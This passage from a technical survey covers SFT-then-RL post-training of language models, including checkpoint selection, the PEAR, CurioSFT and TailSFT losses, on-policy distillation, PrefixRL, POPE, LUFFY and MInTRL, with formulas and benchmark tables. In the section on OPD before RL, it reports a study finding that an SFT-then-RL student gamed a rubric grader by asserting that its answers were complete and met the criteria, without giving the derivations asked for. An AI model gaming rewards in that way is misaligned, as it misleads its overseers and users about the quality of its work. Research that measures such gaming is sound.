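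## Choosing a starting checkpoint and softening the imitation

A developer usually finishes SFT with several checkpoints but can run RL from only one or two. The checkpoint with the best score is often the wrong choice. Pass@k at large k and the loss on unseen traces are better guides, at least among checkpoints that share a training method. Several research groups have also changed SFT, or replaced it with on-policy distillation, so that the model keeps more alternatives for RL to work with.

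### Predicting the result of RL

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Virginia Tech, used more than a million GPU-hours to test how well measurements before RL predict the score after it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematical reasoning traces. They varied the number of traces and passes in some runs, and in others the choice of traces, such as the shortest, the longest or a random sample. They then trained all checkpoints of a given model with the same GRPO recipe, using 16 rollouts per problem, and took the average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks as the final score. One RL run took up to five days on eight GPUs, so a prediction that needed little compute would save a lot of it.

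For Llama, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. A hypothetical example shows how two checkpoints can switch order. One always solves 30 of 100 problems and never solves the rest. The other solves 60 of them, each in a quarter of its attempts, and never solves the rest. Their pass@1 is 30% and 15%, but their pass@64 is 30% and almost exactly 60%. If RL makes a model reliable on every problem it can sometimes solve, their final scores will be 30% and 60%, which pass@64 predicts and pass@1 does not.

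The researchers tested pass@64 as a predictor of final scores, along with the SFT loss on held-out traces from the same collection. This loss rises when a model starts to memorise its training traces, even while its benchmark scores keep improving. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual final scores, where 1 means the predicted order of the checkpoints was exactly right.

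| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traces and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of traces and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of traces | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of traces | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

The improvement is larger for predictions of the score itself. When the number of traces and passes varied, pass@1 explained 29% of the variation among Mistral checkpoints left out of the fit, and held-out loss explained 79%. But each row of the table is based on only 10 to 17 checkpoints. Held-out loss takes almost no compute, but it can't be used to rank different trace sets, because losses on different kinds of text are not comparable. Pass@64 can be used for this, but the researchers sampled 256 responses per problem to estimate it,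 which takes a lot of compute when responses are long.

The experiments also compared training on more traces with making more passes over fewer traces. With a fixed SFT budget, two passes over half of the traces usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Eight passes gave a better score than two after SFT but a worse one after RL. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes, while its final score stopped improving after two.

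Short traces had a similar effect. SFT scores rose fastest with the shortest traces, which were closest to what the models already wrote, but final scores were clearly lower than with randomly chosen traces. This qualifies the finding that small students learn best from short solutions, which came from tests without a later RL stage. Results for Qwen3-4B-Base show why trace sets shouldn't be judged by their SFT scores. Every set of traces selected by length greatly improved the model's score before RL, but most led to a lower score after RL than RL alone. The exceptions were the longest traces and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest.

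All of these runs used the standard SFT loss. Pass@k is less reliable for comparing different training methods. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tried a range of SFT losses on logic puzzles and found that the losses' ranking by pass@k before RL did not always match their ranking after RL. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss with the best pass@1 before RL, which trained only on tokens the model already gave a high probability, had the worst pass@1 afterwards. Even with a single loss, pass@64 can fail to reveal a problem, as it did in Aphale and Liu's overtraining runs.

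### Stopping SFT early

The simplest way to limit overtraining is to stop the cold start sooner. Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WinDOM* with Qwen3.5-2B, on the task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, given an instruction. They ran the same 1,000 steps of GRPO from the cold-start checkpoints at steps 100 and 900.

The training screenshots came from a web-based copy of Windows 11. One cold start used plain SFT on the target's coordinates. The other two distilled from a teacher that received a rough hint about the target's position, and they kept only clicks that hit the target. The teacher was either a 4B model or a running average of the student. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of real screenshots, on which the untrained model scored 60.9%.

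| Cold start | Without RL | RL from step 100 | RL from step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 60.8% | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Distillation from the student's average | 64.5% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| Distillation from the 4B model | 65.0% | 66.3% | 64.4% |

After either form of distillation, RL started from the step-100 checkpoint improved on the best cold-start checkpoint, while RL started from step 900 fell below it. After plain SFT, RL helped from both points, but more from step 100. On the copied Windows screens, however, starting from step 900 was better by three to four points in every case. On one set of real screenshots, the step-900 run with the 4B teacher rose from 49.2% to 52.4% in its first 100 RL steps and then fell to 47.5%, matching the untrained model's score.

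Li Chen and colleagues suspect that low entropy explains the gap between early and late starts. In their logs, the late checkpoint with the 4B teacher produced more groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. But that checkpoint had also trained on the copied screens for 800 more steps, which could have made the model more specialised without reducing exploration. They picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the real screenshots, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. Three repetitions of the best run differed by at most 0.6 points on two of the screenshot sets, which suggests that the gap is real.

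Stopping early saves computation, but finding the best step requires an RL run from each candidate checkpoint. The best step for a 2B model that clicks on icons is also a poor basis for choosing one for a model that writes long mathematical arguments. An undertrained model may still explore at random, as Setlur and colleagues warn.

### PEAR: weighting tokens by what follows

Varied solutions to each problem preserve alternatives by changing the training data. A different approach keeps the data and changes the loss. PEAR is the loss that Zhang and colleagues propose after finding that the best SFT losses could do badly after RL. It multiplies the loss on each token by a weight:

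L = −(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_T log p_T)

wₜ = γ^(T−t) × (pₜ₊₁/bₜ₊₁) × … × (p_T/b_T)

Here pₜ is the student's probability for the token at position t, bₜ is the probability under the teacher, the model that wrote the trace, and T is the length of the trace. The factor γ, set to 0.999, reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. A token's weight therefore depends on how likely the student is to write the rest of the trace, compared with the teacher.

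PEAR weights each token by how likely the student is, compared with the teacher, to write the tokens that follow it, because during RL the student has to continue from its own tokens. Suppose a teacher writes token A and then B and C, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. After A, the student would give B and C only 0.3 and 0.4, so the weight on A is about (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.17. The weight is low because there is little use in learning to start an argument that the student cannot finish. In practice, PEAR limits the ratio of student to teacher probability for each token to between 0.92 and 1.35, so that a few odd tokens cannot dominate. With this limit, the weight on A is 0.85, and it takes about nine unlikely tokens to halve a weight.

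The experiments used students with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and traces from Qwen3-8B. After identical GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43% pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks with PEAR and 39% with plain SFT, while Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 41% and 35%. The largest gain was for a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, which scored 39% with PEAR and 14% with plain SFT. Another 1.5B model scored 28% with plain SFT, twice as much as the distilled model, so PEAR probably helped the distilled model mainly by avoiding damage from the new traces.

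Taking later tokens into account seems to be essential. When the researchers weighted each token only by its own ratio, results after RL were worse than with plain SFT for three of four model sizes.

PEAR adds little computation to training, but it needs the teacher's probability for every token in the traces, which closed models usually do not provide. On logic puzzles, the researchers tried using probabilities from Qwen3-32B, which had not written the traces, instead of the teacher's. A 1.7B student reached the same pass@1 after RL with either set.

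### CurioSFT: holding back overconfidence

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning While Staying Curious* that adding an entropy bonus to the SFT loss was a poor way to preserve entropy. A small bonus hardly changed entropy, and a large one made training unstable. A moderate bonus raised entropy without improving pass@32, because it pushed the model's distribution towards uniform at every token, including names and numbers that have only one correct value.

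Their method, CurioSFT, trains the model partly towards a less confident version of itself:

L = −Σ log pₜ + (α/2) Σ (log pₜ − log cₜ)²

Here cₜ is the probability that a slowly updated copy of the student assigns to the same token at a higher temperature. If the copy's probabilities for three tokens are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 1.3 changes them to 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. The order stays the same, so most of the added probability goes to tokens that were already plausible.

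The temperature depends on how uncertain the copy is. CurioSFT's target is an entropy increase of only 0.05 at a token with an entropy of 0.1, but 0.42 at a token with an entropy of 2, where the reasoning could branch.

Differentiating the loss with α = 1, the setting in the experiments, shows that CurioSFT multiplies the usual SFT update for a token by 1 − log(pₜ/cₜ). If the student's probability pₜ is 0.80 and the copy's probability cₜ is 0.72, the update is about 11% smaller. The second term therefore slows the growth of confidence, and reverses it only when the student's probability is more than 2.7 times the copy's.

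Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 58.7% on six mathematics benchmarks after CurioSFT and GRPO, compared with 53.7% after plain SFT and GRPO. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-4B-Base (51.7% to 54.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (35.1% to 37.1%). CurioSFT took 53.9 seconds per training step instead of 43.2 and required keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

Entropy explains only part of these results. Before RL, CurioSFT had an entropy of 0.43 and plain SFT had 0.31. A method called GEM had the highest entropy, 0.66, but reached only 56.2% after RL. PSFT, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, reached 56.8% with an entropy of 0.32. That is more than half of CurioSFT's gain, with almost no more entropy than plain SFT. Plain SFT itself had twice the entropy of the base model (0.15), so CurioSFT was not simply restoring variety that SFT had removed.

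### TailSFT: dropping traces the model has learned

Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of a trace long after the model can produce it, which takes probability away from other responses. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) temporarily stops training on such traces. It first records each trace's average loss per token under the starting model. In each batch, it then skips a chosen share of the traces, starting with those whose loss has fallen furthest from the recorded value.

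For example, if one trace's loss has fallen from 2.0 to 0.9 and another's from 0.8 to 0.75, TailSFT skips the first, even though its current loss is higher. An idealised version of the loss makes the reason clearer:

L = max(0, log(β π₀(y) / π(y)))

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for trace y, and π(y) is the current model's. The loss reaches zero once the trace is β times as likely as it was at the start. With β = 100, that happens at 1 in 100 for a trace that starts at 1 in 10,000, and at 1 in 10 for one that starts at 1 in 1,000. Correct solutions therefore keep their original relative probabilities, whereas a fixed target would give both traces the same probability.

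Malladi and colleagues prove that a suitable β gives coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT does. The proof assumes that the ideal policy is the starting model restricted to correct responses, so it doesn't apply when a teacher introduces new methods.

TailSFT produced a higher pass@16 than ordinary SFT in 15 of 18 comparisons on OLMo-3 7B, by as much as 17 points. The comparisons covered one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. After GRPO, pass@1 was also higher with TailSFT in all five settings tested, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, even though TailSFT had started RL with a lower pass@1 in the three programming settings. These RL runs used only four rollouts per problem. Better coverage may matter less with larger groups, which are more likely to include a rare success.

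TailSFT adds little computation, since it needs only the starting losses and one more hyperparameter to tune. A developer can estimate beforehand whether it will help by doing an ordinary SFT run and looking at problems the base model solves some of the time. They compare the drops in estimated pass@16 on some of these problems with the gains on others. In the 11 settings where the drops were larger, TailSFT raised pass@16 on these problems ten times and left it essentially unchanged once.

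PEAR and TailSFT can treat the same trace in opposite ways. If a student assigns very low probability to most of a trace, PEAR gives the trace almost no weight, while TailSFT keeps training on it as long as the loss on that trace falls slowly. Each approach could suit its own data. PEAR's traces came from a reasoning model, and small students may be unable to reproduce many of them. TailSFT's came from ordinary instruction datasets, which a 7B model can probably learn in full. Neither paper compares the two methods.

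### On-policy distillation as the warm start

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek-V4 uses after RL to combine specialists, can also come before RL. It changes both the training text, which becomes the student's own responses, and the target, which becomes the teacher's probabilities at every position. Each update reduces the total difference between the two models' probabilities, and the student then generates new responses for the next update.

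The usual measure of the difference is a KL divergence. If p(v) and q(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v, reverse KL is Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), and forward KL is Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)). Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, while forward KL mainly penalises it for putting too little on tokens that are likely under the teacher.

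An example shows the difference from SFT. At one position, the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Forward KL pushes each token's logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's, here −0.4, +0.4 and 0, so the push disappears when the probabilities match. SFT on a trace that contains the second token pushes the logits by −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, and continues until that token has all the probability. Over many traces through the same position, the average SFT push would equal the forward KL push, but most positions in a long trace occur only once.

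*RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation, using Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Before RL, the averages on eight text benchmarks were almost equal, with SFT slightly ahead: 37.8% after SFT, 37.0% after on-policy distillation and 36.5% for the base model. After identical RL, the SFT checkpoint scored lowest, at 47.5%, compared with 51.9% for the base model and 59.2% for the distilled checkpoint.

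Pass@k would not have predicted this either, since pass@64 on problems from the RL training set was 80.4% for the base model and 80.0% after distillation. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation brought the student closer to the teacher's full probability distribution while leaving some probability on alternatives. At words typical of reasoning, entropy was 1.05 after distillation and 0.24 after SFT. However, only the RL stage was the same for all three models, and the base model received no extra training to match the computation used for distillation.

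Distillation's advantage was much smaller with 8B models that also read images. It finished at 63.0%, compared with 61.3% for SFT and 61.7% for RL alone, which is closer to Shen's finding of nearly equal results on geometry problems. When the student learned the teacher's full probabilities on text the teacher had written, it reached 61.9% after RL with reverse KL and 59.2% with forward KL. When it learned them on its own text, it reached 63.0% with reverse KL and 64.9% with forward KL. Softer targets were therefore not enough, and much of the benefit came from correcting the student's own attempts. On the student's text, reverse KL had been slightly ahead before RL, so choosing between the two at that point would have favored the weaker preparation.

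### The same teacher, used in two ways

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) compared SFT and on-policy distillation on health and science questions that have no single right answer. The reward came from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another model checks answers against. For a question about neck pain, for example, an answer gains points for explaining how to relieve the strain and loses points for not saying when to seek medical help. Both methods gave the rubric to the teacher but not to the student. The table shows average rubric scores, out of 1, on held-out HealthBench questions.

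| Student | Teacher | RL alone | SFT, then RL | On-policy distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.567 | 0.612 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.602 | 0.526 | 0.634 |

For the two larger students, more SFT led to lower scores after RL, whereas longer distillation did little harm. Wang and colleagues then tested whether more varied teacher answers would help SFT catch up with distillation. They raised the teacher's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and sampled from a wider range of tokens. The 3B student's entropy rose but stayed below the level after distillation. The extra entropy did not improve the training reward, which after 200 RL steps was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for ordinary SFT and 0.776 for on-policy distillation. These rewards were measured on training questions early in RL,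 so they do not show how well each method would have done by the end of RL.

Better teacher answers did not close the gap either. SFT on the four highest-scoring of eight teacher answers to each question led to about the same result after 300 steps of RL as SFT on the four lowest-scoring.

SFT also passed on a flaw that grew during RL. On a set of science questions, responses from the student trained with SFT and RL increasingly claimed to be complete and to meet the criteria, without giving the derivation the question asked for. By RL step 600, a keyword search found such claims in 75.2% of these responses, and in 1.7% of responses after distillation and RL. When the judge ignored the claims, the average score after SFT and RL fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the score after distillation and RL fell from 0.894 to 0.889. The SFT teacher had been told to maximise its rubric score, so its answers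 may have contained similar claims. In another run without that instruction, the student instead learned to write outlines of answers, so the instruction cannot be the whole cause.

On-policy distillation takes more computation than SFT on stored traces because the student has to generate new responses throughout training and the teacher has to process each one. It also requires access to the teacher's token probabilities and normally a vocabulary shared by both models, which rules out most closed models as teachers. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the gain justifies the extra computation.

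### When on-policy distillation fails

A more accurate teacher does not guarantee a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model with each of two teachers. One was the 7B model from the same series, trained on the same traces. The other was the 1.5B student after RL training. The 7B teacher was slightly more accurate but produced no improvement. With the RL-trained teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between itself and that teacher.

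Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have learned something the student's training did not include. They then reversed the experiment, using the RL-trained 1.5B model as the student. Distilling from the 7B teacher lowered the student's accuracy to about its level before RL, even though the teacher was slightly more accurate than the student. A higher score alone is therefore a weak reason to distill from a larger model.

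The teacher's probabilities also become less useful as a student's response gets longer, because the text may differ more from anything the teacher would produce. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of a student's response, accuracy was 37 points higher than if the student had continued, but the advantage fell to two points after 16,000 tokens. Training worked best with responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. These lengths are short compared with many current reasoning traces.

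Distillation also works poorly when the two models reason in very different ways. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned less from a version of Qwen3-4B trained to answer without long reasoning than from a 4B base model trained with RL, although the two teachers were about equally accurate. At the start, the student's most likely tokens overlapped less with the first teacher's than with the second's. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the first teacher's responses before distillation increased the overlap and improved accuracy throughout distillation. On-policy distillation may therefore need its own SFT stage when the teacher reasons very differently from the student. Generating the traces for that stage takes extra compute, and training on them may bring back some of the narrowing that distillation was meant to avoid. The experiments used students with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy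 only after distillation, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain after RL.

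## Using traces as starting points or grading guides instead of targets

SFT and on-policy distillation train a model to match text or probabilities from another source. A developer can instead show the model the first half of a stored solution and let it write the rest, or give the solution to a grader that scores the model's own attempts. RL then trains only on text the model has written, so the model gets help with hard problems without having to copy a solution it would almost never write.

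### Starting partway through a correct trace

PrefixRL, the method that Setlur and colleagues propose, applies RL to the second half of a solution:

1. The developer samples the starting model on each hard problem until one attempt succeeds, and stores that trace.
2. A program cuts each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. It appends the part before each cut, the prefix, to the problem.
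3. During RL, the model finishes the prefixed problems and also attempts the original ones from the beginning. A check of the final answer gives the reward, and the update skips the tokens in the prefix.

On five example problems, accuracy stayed near zero as the prefix grew, then jumped once the prefix contained a key step. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of 2,000 attempts from the beginning, but in half of its attempts when it starts from the prefix. About 0.4% of eight-rollout groups on the original problem would contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 99% on the prefixed version.

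The quantity that PrefixRL maximises is the sum of the expected rewards on both kinds of problem:

J_prefix(π) = Σ E[r(x, y)] + Σ E[r(x, h + z)]

The first sum runs over the original problems x, where y is a complete response from the policy π. The second runs over the prefixed problems, where h is the borrowed prefix and z is the policy's continuation. Standard RL maximises only the first sum.

### What the two theorems establish

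Adding the second sum could in principle pull the model away from the original goal. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy for the combined objective is also a best policy for the original problems, provided that every stored trace ends in a correct answer and that some policy the model could represent writes every stored trace with probability 1.

In the proof, a policy that writes the stored traces solves every original problem and every prefixed one. With 1,000 problems and 3,000 prefixed versions, for example, it scores the maximum of 4,000. Any other policy that scores 4,000 must also get the full 1,000 from the original problems. The second assumption is reasonable for a large network, which could memorise a small set of traces. But the result applies only to the best possible policy, and training may produce a much worse one.

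A second theorem bounds how far short training stops. With J* the highest achievable average reward and J(π̄) the average reward after T updates, the gap J* − J(π̄) is at most on the order of

√(KL(μ‖π₀)/T) + √(log(T|F|/δ)/N)

Here π₀ is the starting model and μ is the policy that produces the stored traces. N is the number of completions sampled per update, |F| is the number of functions the algorithm can choose from when it estimates how promising a partial solution is, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The second term is the error in those estimates, which shrinks as N grows.

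The first term measures how far learning has to move the model. It grows with KL(μ‖π₀), which is large when the starting model gives the stored solutions low probability, and shrinks with more updates. If μ is the starting model restricted to its successful responses, each of those responses is 1/p times as likely under μ as under π₀, where p is the success rate, so the divergence is log(1/p). This is 7.6 at a success rate of 1 in 2,000 and 9.9 at 1 in 20,000. With 400 updates and the constant from the proof, the first term rises only from 0.19 to 0.22, although finding a success by sampling takes ten times as many attempts on average.

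This reading is more favourable than the theorem justifies. The theorem assumes that μ produces one fixed trace per problem, so the divergence is the negative log-probability of that exact text. A trace of 10,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.1 per token gives a divergence of 1,000, which makes the first term larger than the largest possible reward. The proof is also for natural policy gradient with a separately fitted value estimate, whereas the experiments used REINFORCE. The theorem is more useful for explaining why prefixes help than for predicting how many updates a real model needs.

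Setlur and colleagues illustrate the explanation with an extreme case: a policy must guess a hidden string of binary digits and earns a reward only if every digit is right. With 20 digits, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it receives the first 19 digits, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last one. Given only the first 18, it then has just the 19th to learn, and the process repeats back to the first digit.

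### Gains on problems without a prefix

Surprisingly, RL can improve accuracy on the original problems without training on them. Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems and tested the model at every prefix length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually on the original problems. They call this back-generalization. Training on very long prefixes alone made the transfer much slower, but some gain on the original problems appeared after 800 steps.

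In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) developed a close relative of PrefixRL. The main difference is that POPE takes its prefixes from solutions written by a person or another outside source. The developer tries prefixes of several lengths and keeps the shortest one after which the model succeeds at least once. The developer then prompts the model to study the partial solution and continue from it. Half of the training problems have no prefix.

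Qu and colleagues argue that the model learns to finish a solution from a promising midpoint, so on the original problem it only has to reach a similar midpoint. Reasoning models often recheck and redo earlier steps, which brings guided attempts closer to what the model might write unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the prefix. The model then solved more of the guided problems, but its pass@32 without guidance fell.

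Setlur and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because training also changes how the model begins a solution. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about graphs, and the starting model used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. During RL this share fell steadily, while mentions of Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations, became more common. The same changes appeared early in the model's responses to the original problem, in positions where it had received no training. The model had unlearned a strategy that the prefix demonstrated. This is direct evidence that PrefixRL does more than teach a model to complete borrowed solutions, though it comes from keyword counts on two problems.

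Another experiment used RL to train a model on one problem with a complete solution to a different problem in the prompt. The training problem was about the number of games in a 30-team league and the solved one was about friendships among 300 people, but both reduce to the same kind of graph. After training, pass@4 was 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem. RL on the league problem without the friendship solution in the prompt reached 18%. The friendship solution became only slightly more likely, so the model had not simply memorised it. Putting an unrelated geometry problem in the prompt gave no such benefit.

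The two explanations are compatible, since rechecking earlier steps can make the model's internal state similar with and without a prefix. Both depend on the model already rechecking its steps. A model that always continues from the prefix would probably transfer less.

### Results on 1,000 hard problems

For the main test, Setlur and colleagues trained their Llama model on the same 1,000 hard problems they used to measure entropy. They compared methods at equal computation, including the computation used to find the first correct traces. This search takes less computation per token than RL, because sampling a token takes about a quarter as much as sampling it and then training on it.

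PrefixRL used half as much computation as SFT followed by RL to reach the same training reward. Its final accuracy on the original problems was over three times that of the SFT baseline, a difference of more than 45 percentage points. With Qwen3-4B, the advantage was 30 points. The gains carried over to new problems. The Llama model's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025, another competition.

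PrefixRL also seems to have avoided the narrowing that SFT caused. Its lead on AIME 2025 grew to 18 points at k = 8 and 28 at k = 64. On the training problems, its pass@32 kept rising while that of the other methods levelled off. PrefixRL improved on most of these problems, whereas ordinary RL improved on a small group that it happened to solve early.

Prefixes from another model family also worked. Traces from Qwen3-4B helped Llama about as much as Llama's own, and they took less compute to collect because Qwen solved the problems more often. Traces from Llama helped Qwen less and took more compute to find. Qwen's prefixes also helped Llama less when it trained only on very long ones, so a developer who borrows traces should include some shorter prefixes.

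The SFT baseline had only one trace per problem, which made this a hard test of imitation. Prefixes made better use of the 1,000 traces than SFT did, but the results don't show whether PrefixRL would also beat SFT on many varied solutions to each problem. The Llama model in this experiment had already learned from another model's traces, so PrefixRL also followed an earlier imitation stage.

### Why weighting unlikely traces is unstable

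A more direct way to use stored traces is to add them to the RL update. The policy-gradient formula averages over responses from the current policy π. If another policy b wrote a response y, the standard correction, called importance weighting, multiplies its contribution by

w(y) = π(y)/b(y) = (π₁/b₁) × (π₂/b₂) × … × (π_T/b_T)

where πₜ and bₜ are the probabilities that the two policies give to token t. Small differences multiply. If every ratio in a 1,000-token response is 0.99, the weight is 0.00004. If every ratio is 1.01, it is about 21,000. A few responses can therefore dominate an update while the rest count for almost nothing. The average is correct over an unlimited number of samples, but a training batch contains only a few hundred.

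Even perfect weights would not solve the original difficulty. Suppose the starting model produces a correct trace once in 2,000 attempts, and rejection sampling keeps only the correct ones. A kept trace is then 2,000 times as likely under rejection sampling as under the starting model itself, so its correct weight at the start of RL is 1/2,000. With that weight, the stored trace counts only as much as such a success would count on average in ordinary RL.

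Developers usually limit the variance by weighting each token separately and capping the weights, which gives a biased gradient. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, weights as small as 0.001 at first kept the stored traces' contribution low, but then the size of the gradient spiked and the training reward collapsed. PrefixRL doesn't need these weights because it never computes a gradient on the tokens it takes from stored traces.

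### LUFFY: a stored trace in every group

LUFFY, introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), avoids extreme weights by not applying the exact correction. It puts one correct trace from DeepSeek-R1 into each group with seven of the model's own rollouts. If all seven rollouts fail, the mean reward is 1/8 and the trace gets an advantage of 7/8, so the model imitates the trace most on problems it cannot solve. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the model stops imitating the trace.

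LUFFY treats each of R1's token probabilities as 1, so the developer does not need to know them. The weight on a token is then the model's own probability π, which prevents huge weights because π cannot exceed 1. But a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of only 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.9, so the model mostly reinforces what it would have written anyway. In the first version of the method, entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary RL.

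Yan and colleagues therefore replace π with π/(π + 0.1). Differentiating this shows that the weight on the log-probability of each token becomes

0.1π/(π + 0.1)²

This weight is 0.083 at a token probability of 0.01, peaks at 0.25 at a probability of 0.1, and falls to 0.09 at 0.9. SFT would give all three tokens a weight of 1. LUFFY thus gives the most weight to tokens with a low but not negligible probability under the model, and very little to those with almost none.

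The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other tests cover science and general academic questions.

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other tests | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 45.5% | 57.3% | not reported |
| SFT alone | 44.1% | 47.5% | 192 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2% | 44.8% | 1,040 |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% | 616 |

LUFFY outperforms SFT followed by RL slightly in mathematics and by much more in other subjects, which suggests that its main advantage is preserving abilities outside the training subject. SFT followed by RL used more computing time largely because the SFT model wrote very long responses. SFT alone came within two points of RL with less than a third of LUFFY's compute, so it is still a good option for a developer with a small budget who cares only about mathematics.

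LUFFY can also train models on problems too hard for ordinary RL. On one hard set, Llama-3.1-8B's training reward fell to zero with RL alone but rose steadily with LUFFY. In tests by Setlur and colleagues, however, PrefixRL scored higher than their reproduction of LUFFY on new competition problems.

### POPE: human solutions as prefixes

Human-written solutions to competition problems are often easier to find than correct traces from the model itself. In POPE, a solution only has to guide the model far enough to earn a reward, so its unfamiliar style matters less than in SFT. Qu and colleagues report that many passes of SFT on such solutions made the model memorise them. When they stopped training early, the model couldn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

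POPE trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The trained model reached 58% pass@1 and 83% pass@16 on AIME 2025, up from 48% and 77% before training.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether easier problems could replace the human solutions. They trained on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first than when training on the hard problems alone, but levelled off lower. RL kept improving the model on problems that already earned rewards, and those updates slowed its progress on the others, an effect known as ray interference. Mixing in problems that the model could solve even more reliably at the start led to a worse result still.

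A practical weakness of both POPE and PrefixRL is that they need a model that can interpret a partial solution and build on it. If no prefix of a human solution leads to a success, POPE uses a random short one, which may give RL nothing to reward.

### MInTRL: short corrections during a rollout

PrefixRL and POPE supply the borrowed text before the model starts writing. *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) inserts it when the model makes a mistake. On mathematics problems, a second model, the judge, reads the response after every 512 tokens, up to four times. If the judge finds a step that must be replaced, it deletes that step and everything after it, writes up to 64 tokens, and lets the original model continue. Half of the 16 rollouts on each problem allow these corrections.

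A corrected response mixes text from two policies, so importance weights could again become unstable. Chen and colleagues avoid them with a squared loss:

L = (β log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − A)²

Here π_t is the policy before the update, β controls how strongly training discourages large changes, and A is the response's reward minus the average reward of the uncorrected rollouts. The loss comes from the exact solution to RL with a penalty for moving away from π_t. That solution determines how much each response's probability should change, regardless of who wrote it, so the loss does not involve the judge's probabilities.

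At the start of an update, π equals π_t, and the gradient points in the direction of A∇log π(y), as in an unweighted policy gradient. The borrowed tokens therefore introduce some bias, which the method keeps small by borrowing few of them. In a second version, the loss treats each borrowed token in mathematics tasks as if its old probability had been about 0.8. This strengthens the update towards useful tokens to which the model had assigned very low probability.

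Qwen3-4B-Instruct was the judge and also generated the complete traces for the SFT baseline. The scores are averages over three benchmarks in each subject.

| Training | 1.7B, mathematics | 1.7B, code | 4B, mathematics | 4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.7% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 25.2% | 59.9% | 51.8% | 70.8% |
| MInTRL, original probabilities | 29.6% | 55.6% | 51.2% | 71.9% |
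| MInTRL, fixed probability | 35.5% | 62.0% | 55.7% | 72.6% |

The second version of MInTRL scored highest in every column, but SFT followed by GRPO came within about two points of it on code. For the smaller model, SFT also beat the first version on code and improved on GRPO alone by nearly 13 points. These scores come from each method's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks. At the final checkpoint, the second version still led in every column.

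Results peaked when the judge wrote roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens, and heavy correction did worse than none. A stronger judge from another model family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave mixed results and lowered the 1.7B model's code scores to about 53%, perhaps because its corrections were harder for the student to learn from. Judges also make mistakes. In one example, the model had fixed its own sign error, and the judge replaced the correct result with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues turn the judge off after 200 of the 500 updates, when corrected rollouts have lost most of their advantage.

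### ExpRL: solutions that only the grader sees

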